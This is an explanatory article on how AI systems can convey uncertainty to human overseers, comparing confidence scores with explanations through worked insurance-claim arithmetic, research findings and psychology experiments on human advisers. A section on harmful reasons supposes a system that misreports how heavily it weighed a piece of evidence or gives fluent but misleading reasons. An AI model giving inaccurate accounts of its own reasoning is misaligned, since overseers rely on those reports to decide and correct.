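# Explaining AI Uncertainty to Human Overseers: Reasons Compared with Confidence Scores

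## Confidence scores, uncertainty and explanations

Many organisations use AI systems to produce answers, diagnoses or recommendations, and a person, called the overseer, decides what to do with each one. A confidence score is a number or label that gives the system's estimate of how likely its output is to be right. An uncertainty explanation states what makes the system more or less confident. Both are meant to help the overseer decide how much to rely on a particular output.

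Suppose a home insurer uses an AI system to read the file on each water-damage claim and classify the claim as covered, excluded or partly covered. A claims handler oversees the system. When it returns "covered", she can accept the output and pay, check it by ringing the plumber or rereading the policy, override it and refuse the claim, or pass the file to a senior colleague. Researchers divide up these options in slightly different ways. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) describes a radiologist who approves, refines or ignores what a system has flagged on a scan, and says that when uncertainty and risk are both high, it is often best to suspend judgment and collect more data. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) includes only accepting and overriding, which makes the choice simple enough to write as an equation. Its model omits checking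 and passing on, which matter a good deal when comparing scores with reasons, because a score alone doesn't show the overseer what to check.

The handler can err by accepting a wrong output, which researchers call overreliance, or by rejecting a right one. Knowing the system's overall accuracy does little to help her avoid these errors. If it classifies 90% of claims correctly, she still does not know whether this claim is among the other 10%, so she needs a signal about the individual claim.

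### Where a score comes from

A classifier is a model that picks from a fixed list of classes. It computes a raw number, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. For example, logits of 2.0, 1.31 and 0.21 for the classes "covered", "excluded" and "partly covered" become probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The simplest confidence score is the largest probability, in this case 60%.

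Entropy is a measure of uncertainty that takes in the whole list. The formula is

H = −Σ p ln p,

so one multiplies each probability by its own logarithm, adds the products and reverses the sign. For 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 the three terms are 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, which makes about 0.90 nats (the nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 give about 0.23 nats. The maximum for three classes is 1.10, when all three are equally likely. Entropy and the top probability can come apart: 0.6, 0.4 and 0 has the same 60% favourite as the first example, but an entropy of only 0.67, because the third class is out of the running. Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, use this measure for a model that chooses among three verdicts on a claim: supported, refuted or neutral.

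Large language models write free text, so they usually have no short list of classes to read probabilities from. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) sorts 27 ways of getting a confidence score from them into three families, based on token probabilities, stated confidence and agreement between repeated answers.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token. For a multiple-choice question, one can read the probabilities of A, B, C and D directly. For open questions, *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) describes a two-step method. The model first writes an answer, then a second prompt asks whether that answer is true, and the score is the probability of "true" against "false". Token probabilities measure uncertainty about wording,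 as *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) points out. If "the pipe burst", "a burst pipe" and "sudden pipe failure" are all natural ways to give the same answer, each may get a low probability even though the model is in little doubt about what happened. Asking whether the answer is true avoids this problem. Both methods require access to token probabilities, which, according to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), companies with closed models give outsiders less and less consistently, and not at all for the newest models in several families.

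Stated confidence needs no such access, because the user asks the model how sure it is and the model writes "80%" or "fairly confident". Lin and colleagues appear to have been the first to get a model to state well-calibrated confidence in its own answers. They trained GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, on about 10,000 of its own answers to arithmetic problems, pairing each answer with GPT-3's success rate on that type of problem. They acknowledge that these labels were rough, since "10 × 10 = 100" might get a low one because GPT-3 did poorly on most two-digit multiplications. Later studies often prompt the model without this training. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026), for instance, has the model put a number beside its final answer and divides that number by 100. These numbers are generated text, like the answers they accompany, and how well they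 track the model's errors has to be measured.

Methods in the third family ask the model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, asked a model ten times which energy changes take place in a battery torch. Five answers began with electrical energy and five with chemical energy. Treating those shares as probabilities gives an entropy of 0.69 nats, the maximum for two answers. Free text again raises the problem of paraphrase, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, address by comparing the answers by meaning instead of wording. The drawback of repeated questioning is the extra compute. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) puts the compute for stated confidence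 at roughly one run of the model, while ten repeated answers require ten runs.

### Calibration and metacognitive sensitivity

A confidence score can be good or bad in two ways that are easily confused. One is calibration, which is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are right. If a system is calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Calibration can only be judged over many answers. A common summary is the expected calibration error, which is calculated by grouping answers by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, with more weight given to larger groups.

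Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates a system's right answers from its wrong ones. One measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random right answer has a higher score than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 means the scores do no better than chance, and 1 means every right answer has a higher score than every wrong one.

Take three invented systems that each answer 100 questions and get 70 right.

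| System | Scores on the 70 right answers | Scores on the 30 wrong answers | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | all 70% | all 70% | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | all 100% | all 99% | about 30 points | 1.00 |
| C | 54 at 90%, 16 at 40% | 6 at 90%, 24 at 40% | 0 | 0.79 |

System A is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for deciding which answers to check. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar pattern on some real datasets. System B, which follows an example from Servajean and Servajean, has scores that perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones, yet an overseer who took its 99% at face value would accept every error. System C is calibrated and fairly sensitive, but it still gives 90% confidence to six wrong answers.

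Poor calibration is also usually easier to repair than poor sensitivity. Li and Steyvers note that recalibration after training, which maps old scores onto new ones, can often fix poor calibration. For system B, engineers only need to relabel 99% as 0%. Relabelling can't fix system A, because all 100 answers have the same label. Improving sensitivity typically requires changing the model's design or training.

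### Two kinds of uncertainty

Even a calibrated and sensitive score does not show where the uncertainty comes from. The standard distinction is between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate it with a coin toss and the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili might put both at 50%, which gives the same entropy of 0.69 nats. A dictionary would resolve the epistemic uncertainty about *kichwa* (it means "head"), but no amount of study would settle the coin toss in advance.

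With language models, the aleatoric part often comes from ambiguity in the question. Nan and colleagues asked a model who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. Some answers named Robert Borden, who served until July, and others named his successor, Arthur Meighen. The model had the facts, but the question did not specify the month. The torch question was different because half the answers missed the fact that a battery stores chemical energy.

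Researchers dispute how firm the distinction is. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, show that respected definitions contradict each other even in toy cases. Suppose a learner knows that a coin has either two heads or two tails, but not which. Its epistemic uncertainty is at the maximum under definitions that measure how much the remaining hypotheses disagree, but close to zero under definitions that count how many remain. Conversation blurs the distinction further. The doubt about 1920 looks irreducible as the question is written, but a chatbot that can ask "which month?" can remove it. Kirchhof and colleagues still accept the two terms as a quick way to convey a rough idea. For an overseer, the useful part of that idea is whether anything she could find out would reduce the doubt.

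### Four messages to an overseer

Return to the claims handler and the output "covered", with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Her screen might show any of four messages.

| Kind of message | What the handler reads |
|---|---|
| Confidence score | "Covered: 60%." |
| Hedge | "I'm not sure, but this claim is probably covered." |
| Verdict explanation | "Covered. The plumber's invoice describes a supply pipe that burst on 3 March, and the policy covers sudden escapes of water." |
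| Uncertainty explanation | "Covered, but two documents conflict. The plumber's invoice describes a sudden burst on 3 March. In January the tenant emailed about damp on the same wall, and the policy excludes slow leaks. The cause of the January damp would settle the matter." |

A hedge is a phrase that signals doubt without giving its cause. It conveys much the same information as the score, but less precisely. A verdict explanation states why the system gave its answer, and it need not mention how sure the system is. The one in the table could appear unchanged beside a score of 60% or 99%. Only the fourth message mentions the email, and only the fourth gives the handler a next step, which is to ring the tenant. Uncertainty explanations can also account for high confidence, for example when the invoice, the photographs and a neighbour's statement all point to the same day. Whether messages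 like the fourth lead to better decisions than a plain "60%" is less obvious than the example suggests.

People often confuse explanations of a verdict with explanations of uncertainty, since both look like a few sentences of reasons under an answer. The research literature has encouraged this confusion. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveys more than 100 papers and lists everything that experimenters had shown to decision makers. The list has an entry for model uncertainty, which covers confidence scores, low-confidence flags and ranges of likely values, and half a dozen entries for ways to explain a prediction, but none for explaining the uncertainty. Sun and colleagues find the same gap in automated fact-checking, where systems justify a verdict or attach a number or a hedge to it without showing which evidence conflicts.

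An explanation of a model's answer and an explanation of its uncertainty can point to different features of the same input. In *Conceptualizing Uncertainty*, Roberts, Schulz and colleagues (2025) examined a photograph of a white wolf that an image classifier had labelled a Samoyed, a fluffy white breed of dog. The explanation of the label picked out a Samoyed's ears, face and legs. The explanation of the classifier's uncertainty picked out a wolf's head, fur and legs, so someone who saw only the first explanation would see support for the wrong label and miss the evidence for a wolf.

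Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, go further and argue for explaining a model's uncertainty, instead of its prediction, when the model is uncertain. An uncertain prediction may depend as much on accidents of training, such as the model's random starting values, as on the input, and an explanation of the prediction will reflect those accidents. Sun and colleagues also use the name CLUE for an unrelated method, so it is safer to call the two Antorán's method and Sun's method.

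Either kind of explanation can be plausible (people find it convincing) without being faithful (it reflects what drove the output or the confidence). The message about the tenant's email is plausible. To test whether it is faithful, the insurer could delete the email from the file and run the system again. If the score stayed at 60%, that would suggest that the conflict between the documents had little effect on the system's confidence. A counterfactual explanation includes this kind of comparison in the message: "Without the January email, confidence would be 95%."

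## When a reason helps an overseer and when a score is enough

The argument for giving an overseer reasons as well as a score has three premises. First, a single score can cover doubts that have different causes and call for different actions. Second, the score is itself an output of the model, so the overseer may want grounds for believing it. Third, she may have information about the case that the model lacks, and she can use it properly only if she knows what the score is based on. If these premises hold, a true reason should lead to better decisions than a score alone. Each holds in some situations and fails in others, and simple arithmetic shows which.

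### One score, two kinds of doubt

Suppose accepting a wrong classification costs the insurer 10, a check costs 3, and the system gives every classification a calibrated confidence of 60%. In half the claims, the doubt concerns something the handler can find out, such as the cause of the January damp, and a check always finds and corrects any error. In the other half, the evidence is gone (for example, the plumber threw the pipe away and the landlord replastered the wall), so a check finds nothing.

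With only the score, the handler has to treat all the claims alike. If she accepts everything, 40% of the answers are wrong and the mean loss is 0.4 × 10 = 4. If she checks everything, the mean loss is 5, made up of 3 for checking and 2 for the errors in the second half, which checking doesn't catch, so she accepts everything. If the system also states the cause of its doubt, she can check the first half, with a loss of 3 per claim, and accept the second half, with an expected loss of 4 per claim, which lowers the mean loss to 3.5.

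The gain depends on how the claims divide.

| Share of claims where a check works | Mean loss, score alone | Mean loss, score and reason |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Half | 4 | 3.5 |
| Three quarters | 4 | 3.25 |
| All | 3 | 3 |

The reason helps the overseer only when checks work some of the time, because only then does it change what she does. If checks always worked, she would check everything and lose 3 with or without the reason, and if they never worked, she would accept everything.

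For the arithmetic, a label reading "worth checking" would work as well as an explanation. The obvious candidates for such a label are "epistemic" and "aleatoric", and Antorán and colleagues argue that practitioners can learn different things from the two kinds of uncertainty. But the distinction doesn't neatly separate uncertainty that a check can resolve from uncertainty that it can't. The January damp and the discarded pipe both leave the file ambiguous, so both appear aleatoric from the model's data, but a phone call can resolve only the first. When Le (2023) proposed a user study of the distinction in *Explaining the Uncertainty in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, there was also little evidence on how people use it.

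A full reason can also make the check cheaper, because the handler knows whom to ring and what to ask. Cutting the cost of a check from 3 to 2 would save 1 per claim, even where checks always work.

### Whether to believe the score

Confidence scores are "just another model output", as Le, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals*, put it, so users may want to know why a model is confident before they accept its score. In their example, a model predicts with 70% confidence that an employee will resign, and a sceptical manager asks why the figure is not 40% or less. (Their method answers with changed inputs that would have lowered it.)

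But the explanation is also a model output, so the same sceptic can ask why she should believe it. A track record can support a score without any explanation. If 600 of the last 1,000 answers at 60% were right, the handler has decent grounds for trusting the next 60%, much as people use a rain forecast without knowing any meteorology. The record no longer supports the score when a claim is unlike the ones in it. If the insurer rewrote its leak exclusion last week, she could spot the problem from an explanation that cites the old wording, but not from a score, even one that had been well calibrated for years. So the premise is strongest for new systems and unusual cases.

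### What the overseer knows and the model does not

The third premise is easiest to see in odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A score of 60% is odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a factor. Suppose the January email multiplied the odds of "covered" by 1/6, and a fraud investigator has told the handler that the email is fake. Removing the email's effect means dividing the odds by 1/6, which gives odds of 9, or a probability of 90%.

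That changes her decision. A check costs 3, while accepting has an expected cost of 1 at 90% and 4 at 60%, so at 60% the check is the better choice if it would work. With only the score, she would still know that the email was fake, but not how heavily the system had relied on it, if at all. A verdict explanation that cited only the plumber's invoice wouldn't give her that information either. The correction assumes that the system reports the email's weight truthfully and that this weight doesn't depend on the other documents in the file.

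An overseer with private knowledge does not always need the system's reasons, though. Suppose the handler rings a neighbour who saw water pouring through the ceiling, and she judges this report four times as likely if the claim is covered as if it is not. She can multiply the system's odds of 1.5 by 4 to get odds of 6, or 86%, without knowing how the system reached 1.5. This is valid when her evidence and the system's are independent given the outcome, meaning that once the truth about the claim is fixed, neither helps to predict the other. If the neighbour's statement was already in the file, she has counted it twice, and she could learn this only from an account of what the system used. The condition also fails in the fake email case, because what she knows there is about the system's own evidence.

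Theorists have studied the general problem since the 1970s, and *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) recounts the classic results. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two ideal reasoners must hold the same estimate if they start from the same prior beliefs and have common knowledge of each other's current estimates. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis later showed that, with finitely many possibilities, the two reach agreement by exchanging only their estimates for a finite number of rounds.

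Two parties can agree on a probability without having pooled what they know. Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, give an example in which Alice and Bob each toss a coin in private, and the question is whether the two coins differ. Both say 50%, so they agree at once and learn nothing, although telling each other how their coins landed would have answered the question. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that this false consensus can't happen when the parties' evidence is independent given the outcome. In that case, exchanging probabilities is enough, at least for ideal reasoners who keep doing so. An overseer who reads one score on a screen is in a weaker position, because the system doesn't revise its score in reply.

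### The case for the score alone

If the handler has no information of her own, she can decide from a calibrated score alone. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) note in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that the best policy for a yes-or-no decision with such a score is a threshold. Under the costs above, and with checks that always work, the handler should check every claim that scores below 70% and accept the rest, because at 70% the expected cost of accepting equals 3, the cost of a check. A reason could improve on this policy only if it changed the probability that the claim is correct or the cost of checking it.

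The same paper proves that the simple rule can fail once the overseer weighs the score against her own confidence. In an invented example, the system gives a claim either a 40% or a 60% chance of being covered, the handler is either doubtful or fairly sure that it is covered, and the four combinations are equally common. The table shows the share of claims that are actually covered for each combination.

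| | Handler doubtful | Handler fairly sure |
|---|---|---|
| System at 40% | 60% | 20% |
| System at 60% | 20% | 100% |

The system is perfectly calibrated, since each row averages out to its score. The handler's confidence is also informative, because 40% of the claims she doubts are covered, compared with 60% of those she feels fairly sure about. The best policy is to pay when the system's score and the handler's confidence are both low or both high, which gives the right decision 80% of the time. Hardly anyone would think of paying a claim because both were low. Among policies where higher confidence never changes a decision from paying to refusing, the best is to pay only when both are high, which is right 75% of the time.

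Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez address this by adjusting the score rather than adding explanations. They call a score human-aligned if, roughly, a claim is never less likely to be covered when the system's confidence or the handler's is higher. Calibrating the score separately at each level of the human's confidence is enough to achieve alignment, and a sensible policy can then also be the best one. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that perfect alignment also lets a decision maker learn the best policy more efficiently. So when an overseer's own knowledge conflicts with a score, a better score sometimes solves the problem.

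Li and Steyvers make the most developed case for improving the number. In their model a person can keep her own answer or take the AI's. She knows her own chance of being right, *h*, and how often the AI is right at each level of confidence. Her best policy is to switch to the AI's answer once its chance of being right passes *h*. If the AI's overall accuracy is *a*, her final accuracy is

h[aΦ(r) + (1 − a)Φ(r + d)] + a[1 − Φ(r)],

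where r = (logit h − logit a)/d − d/2. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The AI's metacognitive sensitivity enters as *d*, the gap between its average confidence on right and on wrong answers, measured in standard deviations on the logit scale. The first part of the formula covers the cases where the AI's confidence is too low and she keeps her own answer. The second covers the right answers she takes from the AI. Nothing else about the AI matters, so a less accurate AI can be the better adviser if its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones well enough.

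The experiment tested this on 110 people recruited online. Each participant completed 100 trials with one of five AIs. In each trial, they watched a three-second animation of coloured dots and picked the most common of four colours. They then saw the AI's answer and its confidence, could revise their own answer, and learned the correct one. Participants were right 55% of the time on their own, so putting *h* = 0.55 into the formula gives predictions to compare with the results.

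| AI's accuracy | AI's AUC | Final accuracy from the formula | Final accuracy of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 66% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 71% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 76% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 82% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 77% | 78% |

People who worked with the 55% AI did better than those who worked with any of the three more accurate but less sensitive AIs in the top rows. Its answers were no better than their own, but they could use its confidence to decide whose answer to choose. The formula's prediction is a few points too high for the most sensitive 66% AI, which fits Li and Steyvers's view of the formula as an upper bound for ideal users.

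Whether the result applies to a claims office depends on its conditions. The formula assumes a perfectly calibrated human who understands the AI's scores, and a payoff that counts every correct answer equally. It also treats the human's confidence and the AI's as unrelated from case to case. Sensitivity stops mattering when the human has almost no chance of being right alone, because she should then always defer. The participants had feedback after every trial, so they could learn how reliable a score of 80 was, but a claims handler may wait months to hear that a decision was wrong, or never hear. Participants received no reasons, and there would be little to explain in a dot-counting task.

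Still, the result bears on the worked example above, where every claim had the same 60% score, so the score had no sensitivity. Suppose instead that the score identified every wrong answer, and that the handler could still only accept or check. She would check the 40% of answers that were wrong, at a mean cost of 1.2, and miss half of those errors, at a mean cost of 2. The total would be 3.2, compared with 3.5 when she had the reason. With both the perfect score and the reason, the total falls to 2.6. A perfect score is an extreme case, but an insurer that can pay for only one improvement might do better to make the score more sensitive.

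A fact-checking experiment suggests that scores alone can be a substantial help outside the dots task too. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) had online participants judge whether statements were true, with or without a calibrated probability from GPT-4o. Accuracy was 68.9% without the probability, 72.3% with it, and 72.5% with a crude three-level version. It was highest, at about 75%, when the AI decided the cases where it was confident and people decided the rest, whether or not those people saw the score. The design assumes that a message from the AI affects human accuracy only through the probability it conveys. That assumption failed slightly, but predictions based on it came within 1.6 percentage points of the results for all five arrangements. No group received reasons here either. Agarwal and colleagues also estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol,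 a frontier model of mid-2026, the best division of labour would barely beat leaving every statement to the AI, so neither scores nor reasons would add much on this task.

### When reasons add nothing and when they do harm

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) defines the value of an explanation as how much it improves the expected payoff of a decision. It proves that this value is zero for an ideal decision maker who already has the model's inputs and output. The explanation is computed from those inputs and that output, so it adds no information about the case. Someone who could absorb a whole claims file perfectly, and who knew how often each pattern of evidence went with a valid claim, would learn nothing from a message about the tenant's email.

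Real handlers skim what they read, and Guo and colleagues describe two kinds of limited decision maker whom an explanation might help. The first gets only an unclear view of the evidence, and an explanation can make the relevant part easier to extract. The second has the right beliefs but sometimes picks the wrong action. The theorem also doesn't apply to an overseer who can't see all of the model's inputs. So the value of reasons depends on the overseer's limits, and it should be lowest for short, simple cases that she can read in full.

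Researchers disagree about what makes an explanation useful. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer. If an AI reports that a maze has a way out, a highlighted path lets anyone confirm it in seconds, but a list of the features that influenced the AI does not. They sorted 29 decision tasks from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed verification. In the five where it did, the human and AI together beat either one alone. In 21 of the other 24 they did not, and in the remaining three they did, but people achieved the same with only the AI's answer and confidence score. The pattern is striking, although Fok and Weld already knew the results when they sorted the tasks.

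Guo and colleagues reply that verification is too narrow a test, because a signal that the model is unreliable can help people use their own information better. For example, the uncertainty explanation "two documents conflict" does not verify that a claim is covered, but it can prompt the handler to make a phone call. Fok and Weld's evidence doesn't rule this out, since it is mostly about verdict explanations. A modified form of Fok and Weld's point still holds, because the reason has to lead the handler to something she can check or already knows.

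False reasons can leave the handler worse off than no reasons. In the first worked example, suppose the system names the wrong kind of doubt in a share *e* of claims and the handler always follows it. Her mean loss becomes 3.5 + 2e, so she would do better to ignore the reasons once more than a quarter of them are wrong. The same can happen with the fake email. If the system reports that the email cut the odds by a factor of six when it had ignored the email, the handler will wrongly raise a sound 60% to 90% and accept, with an expected loss of 4 instead of the 3 from a check.

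Persuasive reasons can do harm even when every sentence in them is true. Where checks always work, a handler with only the score checks everything and loses 3 per claim. If she skips the check because she is persuaded by a fluent paragraph in favour of "covered", she loses 4. Fok and Weld cite studies in which simply adding an explanation raised people's trust, in one case regardless of the explanation's quality. Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews is consistent with this. Highlighting the words that had influenced the model raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7.

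In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind asked raters to judge whether sentences written by the company's Gemini models were accurate, with help from an AI fact-checker. The key results come from 280 sentences on which the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower. On the sentences that the AI classified correctly, raters were right 71.3% of the time without help and 84% to 86% of the time when they saw its reasoning and judgments. But on the sentences that the AI got wrong, seeing the same information made raters significantly less accurate than they were without help, and there was no reliable gain overall. Showing a judgment with a confidence score but no reasoning also led to overreliance. Raters who saw only search results and quotations from sources improved to 79.3% where the AI was right and did no worse than unaided raters where it was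 wrong.

These explanations were for verdicts, and an explanation of doubt may be less likely to persuade people of a wrong answer. In a later round, when the raters had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and the full display of reasoning, judgments and confidence made them less accurate than raters working alone.

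## How people judge human advisers who give confidence, reasons or both

Psychologists were studying how people use each other's confidence and reasons long before AI systems gave advice. Their experiments have had mixed results, and much of the difference seems to depend on whether the listener can check the reason.

### Sharing confidence about a faint image

In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) asked pairs of people to find a faint target. On each trial, first one set of six striped patches and then another flashed for 85 milliseconds each. The target was a patch in one of the sets with slightly higher contrast than the others. Each person privately chose which set they thought contained it. When they disagreed, they talked until they settled on a joint answer, and then the experimenters told them the right one.

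The steepness of the curve relating contrast to a person's choices gives that person's sensitivity, *s*. Bahrami and colleagues compared each pair's sensitivity with the predictions of four models of what the two people might exchange. The table adds three worked cases.

| What the pair exchanges | Pair's predicted sensitivity | *s* of 1 and 1 | *s* of 1 and 0.5 | *s* of 1 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
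| Choices only, with a coin toss to settle disagreements | (s₁ + s₂)/2 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Choices only, following whoever has the better record | the larger of s₁ and s₂ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Confidence | (s₁ + s₂)/√2 | 1.41 | 1.06 | 0.92 |
| What each person saw and how reliable it is | √(s₁² + s₂²) | 1.41 | 1.12 | 1.04 |

The confidence formula follows if each person's confidence is the strength of the signal divided by their own visual noise (positive for one set, negative for the other), and the pair adds the two numbers. The signals then add up to s₁ + s₂, and the two independent noises, each of size 1, combine to √2. The pair therefore beats its better member only if the lower sensitivity is more than √2 − 1 (about 0.41) times the higher one. Below that, the pair should do worse than its better member alone, even when both people report their confidence honestly, because the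 sum gives a poor observer's confidence as much weight as a good observer's.

The results fitted the confidence model. In 15 pairs whose members had similar sensitivity, the pair was significantly more sensitive than its better member. In a second experiment, with 11 pairs, Bahrami and colleagues secretly added visual noise to one person's display on some trials. The pairs showed no reliable gain on those trials, and in most cases where the ratio was under 0.4 they did worse than the better member. *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing* reports the same threshold for pairs who communicated by touch and so could hardly share reasons.

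Two more experiments tested the effects of talk and feedback separately. In one, pairs saw each other's choices and learned the right answer after each trial but couldn't talk, and they did no better than their better member. In the other, pairs could talk but never learned the right answer, and they still improved. It is encouraging that Bahrami's pairs improved without feedback, which Li and Steyvers's participants had after every trial, though Bahrami's pairs had conversation to help them.

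Bahrami and colleagues inferred from the fit of their model that pairs exchanged only confidence, but they accept that pairs might have shared more and used it badly. In a related experiment, reported in *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, talking helped pairs, but sharing confidence without words gave no significant gain over no communication. Talking may convey more information than a rating, or words may just be an easier scale for two people to share. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* cites evidence for the second possibility. Partners' ways of expressing confidence grew more alike over time, and the pairs whose language converged most gained most.

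Confidence is also useful only when more confident answers are more likely to be correct. *Does interaction matter?* reports that always taking the more confident person's answer can be more accurate than either person alone, even if the two never interact. The psychologist Asher Koriat found that pairs keep relying on confidence when it is misleading, and then do worse than one person alone.

### Arguments about problems with a demonstrable answer

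People confidently give wrong answers to some logic puzzles. In one, Paul is looking at Linda, who is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick isn't. Is anyone married looking at someone unmarried? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people answer that they can't tell without knowing whether Linda is married.

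Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, gave this puzzle to 215 people online. Each participant answered, rated their confidence and then read one argument for the opposite answer, which the experimenters attributed to an earlier participant. The argument contained no sign of how sure its author was. Of the 166 people who had given the usual wrong answer, 65 (39%) switched to the right one. None of the 19 who had understood the puzzle switched to the wrong one. Participants' own confidence made no clear difference, since among those who had given the usual wrong answer, 36% of the less confident half and 42% of the more confident half switched.

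Trouche and colleagues ran a control experiment to test whether people were following the logic or just responding to persuasive wording. They changed the question so that "cannot be determined" became correct, but kept the same arguments. Of the 26 people who had answered correctly, only one changed her mind.

They also had 98 Swiss students solve the original puzzle alone and then in groups of three to five. The share with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. The analysis covered 11 groups in which at least one member had started out right. All 11 adopted that answer, although in four of them someone else was the most confident member. Afterwards, 39% of the students could solve two new puzzles of the same type alone. Many had therefore learned how the argument worked rather than just deferring to a classmate.

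Trouche and colleagues use an older idea called demonstrability to explain why arguments count for so much in the Linda problem and confidence for so much with the faint patches. An answer is demonstrable if the person giving it has the ability, motivation and time to show why it is right, and the listeners know enough to recognise a correct solution. The argument about Linda contains everything a listener needs to check it, so the speaker's confidence adds nothing once the listener has followed it. The patches disappear after 85 milliseconds, so a partner who is told "I saw it in the second set" has nothing to check. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, found a similar contrast within a single problem. A counterintuitive correct answer spread through large groups that could argue, but hardly or not at all through groups whose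 members could only show each other their answers.

Having a correct argument isn't always enough to persuade a group. Trouche and colleagues also tested 151 French ten-year-olds in groups. On two arithmetic problems, 14 of the 15 groups in which a child had found the right answer adopted it. Another problem asked how much profit a collector makes by buying a stamp for €60, selling it for €70, buying it back for €80 and selling it for €90. The answer is €20, but €10 is tempting. Only 8 of 13 groups settled on the right answer, and the most confident child often prevailed. Trouche and colleagues suggest that the children who were right could explain why the profit was €20, but not what was wrong with €10. They also describe a 1997 study by Paul Zarnoth and Janet Sniezek, in which 7 of 12 pairs adopted a wrong answer to an easy mathematical problem when their more confident member held it.

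These arguments all explain the arguer's verdict rather than any doubt about it. Readers in the experiments with printed arguments also never saw the arguer's confidence, so the results show that a good argument works without a confidence score, but not how the two compare when a reader has both.

A claims file can contain both kinds of task. The handler can read the policy to see whether it excludes slow leaks, so an argument can settle that question. The file may not be enough to prove whether the January damp came from the same pipe, so on that question she has to rely more on the system's confidence and how often it is right at that level of confidence.

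### When a witness's reason lowers belief

In 2015 the psychologists Chad Dodson and David Dobolyi reported that people interpret the same statement of confidence differently depending on the reason given with it. When an eyewitness was certain about a suspect in a lineup and cited a visible feature, such as the suspect's nose, observers judged the witness less confident than one who expressed the same certainty without giving a reason. Dodson and Dobolyi called this the featural justification effect, and at first thought observers were misunderstanding how much confidence the witness meant to express.

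Dodson and Dobolyi (2017) tested and rejected that explanation in *Judging guilt and accuracy*. In one experiment, 240 people saw lineups of six faces with the witness's choice marked. The witness stated his confidence as a number, which leaves little to misunderstand, and the participants estimated how accurate the identification was.

| What the witness gave | Perceived accuracy, witness 100% sure | Perceived accuracy, witness 80% sure |
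|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 87% | 69% |
| Confidence and a reason nobody can check ("I would never forget him") | 86% | 67% |
| Confidence and a facial feature ("I remember his nose") | 64% | 55% |

Observers found a witness who was 100% sure and cited the suspect's nose less credible than one who was 80% sure and gave no reason. Dodson and Dobolyi attribute this to observers seeing that the nose is ordinary and concluding that it can't distinguish the suspect from the other men. A further experiment with 546 people supports this explanation. Citing a feature lowered perceived accuracy by 19 points when observers saw the whole lineup, 14 points when they saw only the suspect and 7 when they saw no face. Other researchers found no such drop when the suspect had a feature that stood out, such as very bushy eyebrows.

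It is sensible to check a reason against the evidence, but a witness who gives no reason escapes the check, even though he may be relying on the same feature. The discount may even be backwards. Dodson and Dobolyi point to research in which people recognised faces more accurately when they remembered a specific feature than when a face merely seemed familiar, but they add that nobody knew whether this held for witnesses' stated reasons. Dobolyi's doctoral dissertation, *The Role of Feature and Familiarity Justifications* (2015), offers some evidence that it does. Among witnesses who picked someone from a lineup, those who cited familiarity were less accurate than those who gave other kinds of reason.

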